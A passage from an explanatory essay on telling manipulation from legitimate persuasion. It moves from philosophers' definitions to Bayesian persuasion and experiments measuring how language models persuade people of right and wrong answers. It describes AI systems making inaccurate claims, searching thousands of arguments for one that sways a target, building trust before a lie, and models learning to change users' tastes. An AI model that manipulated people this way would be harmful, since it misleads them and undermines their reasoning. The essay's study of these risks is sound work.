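He added the second condition because of an odd case in which someone can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition would never identify a careless sender. The second might not either, since the sender has no other method to choose. This hardly matters for the director's AI, because Spock's new belief would rest on a valid proof however careless the sender was.

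Massimo Renzo's definition, which the encyclopedia also quotes, puts the most weight on intent. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses the person's ability to reason rather than disabling it.

The three definitions can differ on whether the sincere caller in version C, who thinks the director ought to be ashamed of her budget, is manipulating her. On Noggle's original account, he is not. On Renzo's, he is only if he means her to give in for a bad reason, such as wanting some peace in the evenings. On Gorin's, he is if he knowingly uses a method that would work whether or not he was right. On Klenk's, he is if he doesn't care whether his method tracks reasons, and his promise to go on until she gives in suggests that he doesn't.

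### Klenk's case against trickery

Pressure is only one of Klenk's objections to the trickery account, which he wants his own account to replace. He also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, expecting their anger to rally his own supporters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist remarks, so the politician hasn't given his opponents a faulty emotion, yet he seems to have manipulated them. Klenk's other example is a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils will take it. The manager wants them to eat salad and doesn't care whether they reason badly, so if the placement leads them to choose their lunch for poor reasons, that is a side effect.

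A defender of the trickery account could say that these people break another norm, such as a norm against insincerity. Klenk replies that this norm applies to the influencer, whereas Noggle's ideals apply to the target's beliefs, desires and emotions. He argues that once the account includes norms for influencers, it no longer needs the ideals for targets.

The sexist politician is a good counterexample, but Klenk has trouble distinguishing manipulation from legitimate influence himself. He thinks a politician manipulates voters if she wins them over with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment herself. He also thinks a marketer can put up a poster about a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care what happens to its readers. Klenk would say the marketer may still care whether his poster informs people. But marketers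 mostly choose posters because they sell the product, which seems very similar to what the politician did.

### Comparing success when right and when wrong

All of these definitions concern the influencer's choice of method. It would be more useful for the director's AI to know whether the method would have worked on her if its conclusion had been wrong. Someone can estimate that without knowing what anyone was thinking, by comparing how often the method works when its conclusion is right and when it is wrong.

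The first rate divided by the second says how much a success is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (success rate when right ÷ success rate when wrong).

Suppose the AI starts from even odds that a claim is true. One method persuades 60% of people when a claim is true and 15% when it is false, a ratio of 4. If the AI learns that this method worked on the director, the odds that the claim is true rise to four to one, a probability of 80%. A second method, with rates of 60% and 55%, has a ratio of about 1.09, so the same success raises the probability only to about 52%. The two methods are equally good at convincing people of true claims, but the second is nearly as good at convincing them of false ones.

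A method that convinced everybody of everything would have a ratio of exactly 1, and its success would be evidence of nothing. Readers made a related point about safeguards in comments on "Hacking Humans", a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. If an AI could convince anyone of anything under some condition, requiring that condition would give no protection. For example, a rule that an AI may influence people only through open conversation would be worthless against an AI that could convince anyone of anything that way.

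The starting odds matter as well. If a claim had a 10% chance of being true, successful persuasion by a method with a ratio of 4 would raise that to about 31%. And if an advocate argues for true claims nine times out of ten, people who believe him will usually be right even when his method has a ratio close to 1. So the AI needs to know how honest and well informed the advocate is, separately from how his method works.

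This view gives sensible results in several versions of the foundation case. In version A, the advocate gave the director the contrary studies and the names of his critics, so she had a fair chance of finding out if his evidence was weak. In version D, the forger could have invented equally moving studies whatever the truth about hens. The nightly shaming in version C would presumably have worn the director down just as well if the caller had been wrong.

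The farm visits in version E do well on this test, which is an advantage of the approach. If the hens had been healthy, the director would have seen that and probably come home feeling differently, unless the farmer had staged what the director saw. The AI can therefore give the visits some weight without treating them as an argument.

### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues measured both rates for an AI and for people in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). They recruited 1,242 people online, and 888 of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, while the rest discussed each question in a live chat with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat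 partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

The researchers then ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the two question types that both experiments used, trivia and illusions. The table gives the share of people who chose the answer their partner argued for. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

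| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Humans, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 71% |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusions | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 | 73% |
| Humans, trivia and illusions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 | 76% |

Claude was more persuasive than people whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but its advantage was about three times as large for wrong ones. DeepSeek beat people by a statistically significant margin only when it argued for wrong answers. So when either model persuaded someone, that was weaker evidence that the answer was right than when a person did, even though neither model was less persuasive than people overall.

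These shares overstate the persuaders' effect because they include people who would have given that answer anyway. In the first experiment, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Someone who ignored their partner would therefore have "agreed" with about 70% of the arguments for right answers and 30% of those for wrong ones, which is also a ratio of 2.4.

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. Persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so when Claude changed someone's answer, it was slightly more likely to be for the worse. One reason is that people who are right 70% of the time have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The director could be in the same position if she had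 thought carefully about her budget before the advocate appeared.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how the persuaders wrote. Claude used about 70 words per chat, while people used 14. Claude also used more words like "completely" and "totally", and when the researchers tested five features together, only these words helped explain its advantage. The researchers warn that word counts don't capture how the persuaders used the words. But if confident wording did help Claude, that would partly explain the poor ratio, because a persuader can sound certain about any claim.

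Quiz takers got better at resisting Claude's arguments. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mostly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After people had confidently stuck to a right answer against Claude's arguments, and so had caught it being wrong, their rate of agreement with it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The director has no comparable way to catch an advocate being wrong about how much hens matter.

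Newer models may have different rates. People also vary, with individual quiz takers agreeing with Claude from 10% to 100% of the time. The ratio also depends on what counts as the same method. The advocate's calls in version C could count as telephone calls, moral criticism or shaming a tired person at night, and each description might produce a different ratio.

### Which reasons count

Researchers can measure these rates only when they know the right answers, as they do with a quiz. They have no answer key for whether the foundation should help hens before homeless people. The AI could use a persuader's record to judge the factual premises behind the director's new value, such as how many hens have broken bones or how well the shelter programme was working, but not to judge how much a hen's pain matters.

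Using moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way would not solve this problem, because it treats majority opinion as correct. Researchers could measure how often a method persuades people that cruelty for fun is wrong, and how often it persuades them that it is fine. But in a society that accepted slavery, the same kind of test would have given arguments against slavery a low score.

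Success on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. In one of Gorin's cases, someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months prepares by giving his victim only sound arguments and sensible advice. His record would be excellent on the day he told the lie. An AI system could build trust in the same way, by being reliable about everything its users can check.

The definitions have a similar problem, because they all refer to reasons without specifying which kind. The encyclopedia's entry lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, among others, and says this approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders choose between them. The director's own earlier reasons would support almost no new basic values, and using moral or objective reasons would again require the AI to know how much hens matter.

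In a case Klenk describes, there is plenty of evidence that Bart should vote for Biden, but because of whom Bart trusts, he can take in only the evidence for Trump. Bart likes donkeys and believes that anyone associated with them should be in office, so Kelly wins him over by pointing out Biden's association with donkeys. Kelly has led Bart to a conclusion that objective reasons support, but by a route that has nothing to do with those reasons. Klenk says he isn't sure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. His own account seems to imply that Kelly did, since Kelly chose to mention donkeys because that would sway Bart.

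This dispute does not arise for factual premises. Whatever the director cares about, she has a reason to want true beliefs about the hens and the hostels, because otherwise her money won't do what she wants.

### Influence without a manipulator

Gorin and Renzo both define manipulation as requiring intent, so by their definitions the app in version F did not manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia's entry credits Jessica Pepp and colleagues with a looser sense in which machines can manipulate, and Sven Nyholm with the term "manipulation-like" influence. Neither the looser sense nor Nyholm's term helps the AI decide what to do about the director's new value.

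Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the person who was influenced, which is closer to what the AI needs. He asks the reader to imagine that Iago was a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong, whether or not a cyborg can have intentions. It would be wrong even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, because Othello could complain that he had come to a true belief in a bad way. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can be a source of injustice without having intentions.

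But the AI would then have to work out what the video company owed the director, which is itself a hard question. The category also leaves out cases that should worry the AI just as much. Klenk says that if Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Yet his belief would have been no more reliable than it was when Iago manipulated him.

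AI researchers have run into the same problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to describe manipulation that no designer intended. It sorts possible definitions by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decisions to its reward through that thing. For a video app, the path might be:

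clip shown today → what the user likes tomorrow → time she spends watching tomorrow

If training rewards the total time she watches over many days, the system has an incentive to change her tastes, because doing so can increase the reward. It has no such incentive if training rewards only the time she spends on the current clip, because her later tastes don't affect that reward. The app in version F ranks each clip by how long she is likely to watch it, so it may have had no incentive to change her tastes. But Carroll and colleagues add that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting such a system to increase profits could still push it toward changing them.

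A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues turned to intent, which they defined without assuming that machines have minds. On their definition, a system intends an effect if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One proposed check is to change what the system's actions do and see whether it adapts. If users stopped responding to farm clips and the app found another way to keep their attention, its influence would look planned. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no agreed way to measure intent.

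They thought covertness was probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong about Janice, who knows that her father is making her feel guilty and cancels her holiday anyway.

To identify harm, researchers would have to compare the user with how she would have turned out without the system. It isn't obvious what to compare her with, because she might have used a different app or read a novel instead, and either could have changed her too. Somebody also has to decide which outcome is better. Carroll and colleagues didn't combine the four features into a definition. They concluded in 2023 that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody could rule out that AI systems were learning to manipulate people.

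Incentives are the most useful of the four to the director's AI, because it could look for them without judging her values or anybody's motives. But the AI would need to know how the company trained the app, which companies seldom publish. Even if the app had a clear incentive to change her, it might not have done so.

The company is most clearly manipulative on Klenk's account of careless influence, because it chose its ranking rule to keep people watching and seems not to have cared whether the clips revealed any reasons to them. The director's new value is a separate matter. A clip from an unusually bad farm would have held her attention at least as well as a typical one. So if she now believes that most hens live like the ones she saw, the fact that the feed convinced her is very little evidence that she is right. The AI can check that belief against farm inspections or surveys.

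If the belief turns out to be true, the AI has no good reason to count the feed's influence against her. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds. If clips of people sleeping in doorways had held her attention instead, she might have doubled the shelter budget, and the feed would not have been evidence for that decision either.

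## Manipulation by true statements and sound arguments

People can acquire values legitimately without hearing any argument for them. Some philosophers also think a person can manipulate others without saying anything false or arguing badly. If they are right, a change produced by good arguments isn't always legitimate, and the director's AI can't stop investigating as soon as it finds good arguments behind her new value. The advocate in version B gave her reasons too, and everything he told her was true.

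### Gorin's argument

Gorin defends this view in his 2014 paper against the idea that manipulators always bypass or subvert reason. Jones, the sceptical candidate who quotes Scripture, gets him only part of the way, because Jones gives his voters a false picture of himself, and one could say that this subverts their reason. Gorin therefore needs a case in which nothing false or irrational enters the target's thinking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

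1. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect on the target, not for whether they justify anything.
2. Good reasons sometimes have as much effect as bad ones, or more.
3. So a manipulator will sometimes offer only good reasons.
4. Someone who understands good reasons and acts on them is using her rational capacities just as she should.
5. The person who offered the reasons may still be manipulating her.
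6. So manipulators don't always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities.

Gorin takes the first premise from Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators judge reasons by how effective they are. He thinks she missed that such manipulators will use whichever reason works, which may be a good one. Her definition of manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones would then be too narrow.

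Most people would grant everything except the fifth premise, which Gorin supports with examples. In one, a presidential candidate, Green, cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She asks polling experts which policies are popular, adopts those policies regardless of her own views, and argues for them persuasively. She wins, then aggressively cuts emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. Green's voters therefore did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

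Gorin's other example is the man who spends two months giving a woman sound arguments to prepare her for an outrageous lie. He has to leave the country before he can tell it, so she never hears anything false from him and is better informed than before. Gorin thinks that if she read his journal a year later, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her all along.

In a darker case, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over and kills himself. James didn't cloud his cousin's judgement or exploit a bias. One could reply that Jacques's reasoning led him astray, because he was wrong to think atheism gave him a reason to die. That reply doesn't work for Green's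 case, because her voters reached the right answer.

### Is something else wrong in these cases?

A natural objection is that the wrong in these cases is deceit or malice, not the use of sound arguments. Green hid her priorities, the man with the journal was planning to lie, and James wanted his cousin dead. We can condemn all three for this without supposing that anyone can manipulate people with sound arguments.

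This objection is a weaker reply to Gorin than it looks, because he is arguing about what manipulation is and doesn't claim that it is always wrong. Someone could agree that Green's concealment explains why she acted badly and still say that she manipulated her voters. To defeat the argument, the objector has to show that Green didn't manipulate anyone, but most people's first reaction to the story is that she did.

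Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is wrong in itself. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Sophie Gibert, holds that the important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. It says Gibert's apparent counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable.

The director's AI doesn't need to settle that debate, but the objection is useful to it. If Green's voters learned everything about her campaign, they would be angry about the emissions cuts but would have no new reason to doubt the policies she argued for, because her arguments were good. The woman who reads the journal should stop trusting the man who wrote it, but she needn't give up what he proved to her. Likewise, if the advocate in version A turned out to have been trying to get a job at an animal charity,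 the AI should trust him less in future and judge his past arguments on their merits.

Gorin shows that sound arguments can be used to manipulate people, but his examples give little reason to distrust the conclusions of those arguments. We would have good reason to distrust them only if something were wrong with the evidence as well as the speaker's motives.

### Leaving out true facts

In an earlier draft, Gorin describes a medical researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers for a drug trial. He tells them truthfully that the new drug often has serious side effects, and that in a preliminary study it extended life twice as long as the standard drug did. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. Many people would prefer one fairly comfortable month to two miserable ones. The volunteers reason sensibly about what he told them, and some join the trial who wouldn't have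 if they had known the full figures.

True statements can also produce a false belief. David and Jack are both interested in Susan, who is Catholic, and David knows that Jack prefers to date Catholics. David truthfully mentions to Jack that he saw her going into a synagogue. She was there to discuss a charity event with the rabbi, but Jack concludes that she is Jewish and gives up.

Both men are trying to mislead, but the advocate in version B may not be. He may sincerely think that hens matter more and that news about the shelter programme would only confuse the director. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) defines "rational manipulation" to cover people like him. His example is Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion, which she thinks is true and well supported. She deliberately withholds some facts about fetal development because Bob would count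 them against her view and she thinks he would be mistaken to do so. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold them.

The definition excludes much ordinary one-sidedness. Nobody has time to say everything, so Breakey allows a persuader to lead with the points she considers most telling. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse the longer the conversation lasts. Leaving out the shelter programme would have been reasonable in a ten-minute meeting, but the advocate had six weeks with the director.

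The listener's expectations also matter. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that a salesman won't recommend the shop next door. Breakey thinks the charge of manipulation mostly doesn't apply in such cases, because listeners can look elsewhere for the other side. But expectations can be unclear. If someone's best friend sells cars, she may assume he will be frank with her as a friend, while he assumes she knows he is at work. After six weeks of regular contact, the director might have started to think of the advocate as a friend.

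Breakey also excludes facts that the listener already knows. The director runs the foundation, so she may already have known the shelter figures. If so, the advocate didn't keep her ignorant of them, although he may have kept her from thinking about them.

One of Breakey's objections to rational manipulation is that Bob, even if his new belief is true, doesn't know the case against it, so he may drop it when he comes across the facts Anna left out. This objection is particularly useful because an AI could look for that weakness without knowing whether Anna was right about abortion, or the advocate about hens.

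### A judge who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selection can work even on a listener who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both think it is 30% likely.

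The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows what he chose. If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

He can do better with an investigation that clears only some of the innocent. It always produces a finding of "guilty" for guilty defendants, but it also does so for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

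| | Finding of "guilty" | Finding of "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Actually innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After a finding of "guilty", the judge applies Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | finding of "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%.

That just reaches her threshold, so she convicts. The prosecutor gets a conviction in 60% of cases, although both know that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

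No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge can't expect the results to move her in either direction, so her estimates of the probability of guilt after the investigation must average 30%. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 50%. If she convicts a share *c* of defendants, those cases contribute at least *c* × 0.5 to the average. That can't be more than 0.3, so *c* can't be more than 0.6. The prosecutor reaches that limit by making her exactly 50% confident of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

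The investigation does not make the judge more accurate. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is right in 70 of 100 cases. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 who are innocent. She reasons correctly and is right to convict given what she knows, but only the prosecutor benefits.

So a persuader can use honest evidence and a listener's flawless reasoning entirely for his own ends. The example doesn't show that he misled the judge, because when she convicts, she correctly thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. A finding of "guilty" is real evidence even by the ratio test, since it is more than twice as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. An AI assistant advising the judge would have no reason to correct her beliefs, but it might reasonably tell her to demand a better investigation.

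The judge's values also stay the same. The prosecutor changes her beliefs about defendants, but the judge still minds convicting an innocent one as much as before. The example therefore applies most directly to the factual premises behind the director's new value, such as how badly most farms treat their hens.

### When the listener doesn't know how someone chose the evidence

Knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation protects the judge. Suppose she wrongly believes that it always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that finds everybody guilty, and report each result honestly. The judge convicts all 100 defendants, certain each time that she is right, but only 30 are guilty, so her accuracy falls from 70% to 30%.

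She would also be worse off than if she had refused to listen. If she knows how an investigation was designed, it cannot leave her worse off than before, because she can ignore it. She loses that guarantee if she is wrong about how someone produced or selected what she hears.

A listener can sometimes draw conclusions from silence. If the director knows that the advocate has the latest shelter figures and he never mentions them, she can infer that they don't help his case. But she has to know that he has them, and in version B she would also have to know that he had tried out his facts on earlier donors, which few people would guess. She can expect some selection because she knows he is an advocate, but she can't work out from that whether he picked the best three facts out of five or out of five hundred.

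### How AI systems persuade with information

Researchers now have a good deal of evidence that AI systems persuade people largely by giving them information. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* describes a 2023 study in which people rated political messages by GPT-3, an early language model, as more evidence-based and better reasoned than messages by humans. The human messages relied more on personal experience and vivid imagery, and were about equally persuasive.

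Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people agreed with a political position and checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models made.

Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, conversations averaged more than 20 checkable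 claims, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

That comes to six or seven inaccurate claims in a single conversation, so "persuasion by information" can mix versions B and D. A listener can't check 20 claims during the conversation. An AI could check them afterwards from the transcript, and might find that the argument for her new view depends on the false ones.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. The models mostly used facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers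 stopped them from doing so. They made some inaccurate claims, and the models supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

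These results concern political attitudes, candidates and donations, all of which can change while a person's values stay the same. A voter who learns that a tax would raise less money than she thought may turn against it without caring any less about public services. A donation is closer to the director's case, but someone may give because she has learned that a charity is effective, or because it is awkward to refuse. To measure a change of values, researchers would have to ask people how much something matters to them for its own sake, separate the answer from any change in their factual beliefs, and ask again weeks later. We can't tell from these experiments whether the director's new priority would be much harder to produce than a 10-point shift on a candidate.

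### Searching for the argument that works

People usually treat being convinced by an argument as a sign that the argument is good. If the director heard one argument for helping hens and found it compelling, her reaction is some evidence that the argument is good. Her reaction is much weaker evidence if the persuader considered thousands of arguments and showed her only the one that would convince her.

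A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each argument for a correct conclusion has a 1% chance of convincing her, and each argument for an incorrect one has a 0.1% chance. The persuader can predict her reactions perfectly, perhaps by practising on a model of her, and presents an argument only if it will succeed. If he has *n* arguments to choose from and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one would convince her is

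1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *q* is the chance for a single argument. The last column of the table shows what an observer who started with even odds should think after learning that she was convinced.

| Arguments to choose from | Chance of success if the conclusion is right | Chance of success if it is wrong | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 61% |
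| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 51% |

If a persuader has only one argument, a listener's being convinced by it is strong evidence for its conclusion, but it is almost no evidence if the persuader chose that argument from 3,000 because it would convince her. She hears one persuasive argument either way, and her experience of thinking it through may be exactly the same. If she had heard all 3,000, she would have seen how many failed to convince her, and the persuader withheld that evidence.

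The search doesn't make the conclusion false, and the search doesn't always matter. A mathematical proof that a computer finds after a billion failed attempts is still a proof. A sound argument in the strict sense has true premises from which the conclusion must follow, so the conclusion is true however someone found the argument. If the director could establish that every premise was true and every step valid, she could ignore where the argument came from.

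But she seldom can. She may not be able to check a premise about how hens experience pain, and she may miss a small slip in a long chain of reasoning. A search for whatever convinces her will tend to pick out the errors that she in particular doesn't notice. Most arguments about priorities also aren't proofs. "Hens suffer in these sheds, and it would cost little to help them" gives her a reason to fund animal charities, but it doesn't follow that hens should come before homeless people. A persuader could pick the true considerations that sway her most and never mention the rest.

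McKenna thinks it wouldn't be irrational to let an AI's arguments change one's mind. Someone who hears good arguments against a tax from a chatbot and becomes less confident in the tax is responding to new evidence. He sees no reason to trust AI-written arguments less than human ones unless AI systems are less reliable. That seems right for any argument the listener can assess for herself. But when she can't assess an argument, it matters how the persuader chose it, and a persuader can search for arguments that will sway her without being unreliable about any particular fact.

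McKenna's main worry is that people won't hear a fairly representative sample of the arguments on each side, which they need because nobody can think of them all. An AI can argue for almost any position on request, and only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, so those companies could come to dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". The same imbalance can arise in one conversation. The advocate's AI might give the director ten excellent arguments for hens, while she has only the arguments for the homeless that she can think of herself.

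It isn't clear how well anyone can do this today. In a 2024 experiment that McKenna reports, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human debaters when it had no personal information about its opponents, and significantly more persuasive when it was given details such as their age, gender and politics. The much larger *Science* study found that tailoring messages to individuals made little difference compared with training and instructions. That is reassuring about simple tailoring. But months of someone's emails would reveal far more about her than a list of demographic details, and neither experiment gave a model thousands of attempts at persuading a simulation of its target.

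### Opponents, announced rules and independent sources

Courts deal with one-sided evidence by letting the other side speak. An advocate for the homeless would soon have told the director how well the shelter programme was doing. He would also have had a motive to find the weakest point in each argument for hens, which she and her AI might both have missed.

Hearing from both sides works best when they are evenly matched. If one side has an AI that outperforms champion debaters and the other has only an overworked hostel manager, the director may learn more about the advocates' resources than about her own priorities. Both advocates can also leave out the same thing. Neither has a reason to mention malaria, though fighting it might be a better use of the money than either cause.

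Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a listener can be worse off with more advocates, or with better outside information. They analyse people who have evidence and decide whether to disclose it. This can happen when disclosing is burdensome, because each person may disclose less if he expects others to speak. For example, an advocate for the homeless who would have commissioned a careful survey might not do so if he knew that three other charities were writing to the same person.

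Another remedy is to make persuaders announce how they select their evidence. The judge was safe because she knew the design, and the director would be safer if she knew that the advocate had tested his facts on earlier donors. But the director also has to know that he followed the rule he announced. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a version of this problem. A firm deciding how much to invest reads a central bank's report, but can't tell whether the report follows the bank's announced procedure or a political leader dictated it.

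In the courtroom example, even a little tampering would make a trusting judge less accurate. Suppose that in one case in five, the prosecutor ignores the announced investigation and reports "guilty" regardless. The share of innocent defendants reported guilty rises from 43% to 54%, so a defendant reported guilty has only a 44% chance of being guilty. A judge who trusted the announcement would convict 68% of defendants and be right 62% of the time, while one who knew about the tampering would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

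Real listeners also don't calculate as well as the judge. The experiments on defaults found that people who knew about an influence often failed to correct for it. If the advocate announces, "I chose these facts because they work on donors," he may seem honest, and the director might trust him more.

The director could instead get her facts from someone with no stake in the result, such as a farm inspector or a research institute. This is probably the best of the three remedies for factual questions, because she wouldn't need to know what the advocate left out. An inspector's survey covers the good farms as well as the bad ones. But independence is hard to verify when persuaders can fund research or fill the internet with their own material.

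In the foundation case, the AI has been paying the shelter's invoices, so it probably knows how the programme is doing and could tell her. But it has to choose what to tell her. If it looked up everything that counts against the advocate and nothing that supports him, it would be doing to her what he did, but in favour of her old budget.

### Telling version A from version B

With a complete record of the six weeks, the AI might notice that the conversation has two sides in version A but only one in version B.

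A competent persuader could remove most of that difference. In version B, the advocate could include a few contrary studies that are easy to answer and recommend two critics who argue badly. If he had learned from trials on earlier donors that admitting a weakness made people trust him, he would admit one. The transcript could then match version A almost word for word, because the two versions differ in what he knew and chose not to say. He might even have arrived at exactly the arguments an honest advocate would have used, as Green did with her policies.

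The AI's job is even harder when it has only a partial record. A single call in version A might cover only the case for hens because the advocate had dealt with the objections the day before. An AI that demanded balance in every conversation would wrongly treat him as a manipulator.

So the AI would learn more from what the director hasn't heard than from what the advocate told her. It could ask what an informed person on the other side would want her to know, and whether she already knows it. That would include the shelter's results and perhaps the best replies to the arguments that moved her. In version A, she should have heard most of this. If she has, it hardly matters whether the advocate valued honesty or had just found that it worked on donors.

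In version B, she would find some of it new. She might read it and still think hens come first, in which case her value doesn't seem to depend on what he left out. Or she might say she would never have moved the money if she had known. If she read it and dismissed it at once, her reaction would be harder to interpret, because she may have good answers, or six weeks of selected facts may have settled the matter before she saw the rest.

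## Detecting manipulation in conversations and behaviour

Even if the director's AI settled on one definition of manipulation, it would still have to recognise it. The AI might have a transcript of the six weeks, but more often it would have only the decisions the director made afterwards. Researchers have studied both kinds of evidence.

### From definitions to cues

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, is an early attempt to turn the philosophers' accounts into something people can look for in an AI's messages. It defines rational persuasion in the usual way, as persuasion through facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. It counts an AI's message as manipulative if the message is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting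 biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade that person's decision-making.

This definition borrows from several accounts. Misrepresentation comes from the trickery account, exploiting biases resembles Rudinow's use of weaknesses, and degraded decision-making recalls the idea of subverting reason. The definition also does not depend on what the AI intended. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because the same conversation often contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body.

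Researchers at Google DeepMind later picked eight cues from this work, after consulting academics in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- appeals to guilt, which make someone feel that she has acted badly or is doing so by not acting
- appeals to fear, which stir up excessive emotion by exaggerating dangers or inventing them
- othering and maligning, which set up an out-group and blame it unfairly
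- doubt in the environment, which undermines trust in the people around her or in institutions such as the news media
- doubt in her own perception, which includes gaslighting
- false promises of a reward that is very unlikely to arrive
- pressure to conform to other people's norms
- false urgency or scarcity

As defined, some of these cues require the scorer to know more than others. An appeal to guilt counts whether or not the guilt is deserved, so Janice's father would trigger the cue on both weekends, including the one when he wanted her to return the embezzled money. The honest advocate in version A might trigger it too, by pointing out that the director's budget does nothing for animals she knows are suffering. An appeal to fear counts only if the fear is excessive, so the scorer has to know how great the danger is.

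A scorer looking for these cues would easily detect the nightly shaming in version C. It probably wouldn't flag version B, since none of the eight cues covers leaving out true facts. It might also miss the forged studies in version D, which fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition because they misrepresent information, but don't promise the director a reward or threaten her with a danger. Versions E and F contain no messages to score.

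### Google DeepMind's experiments

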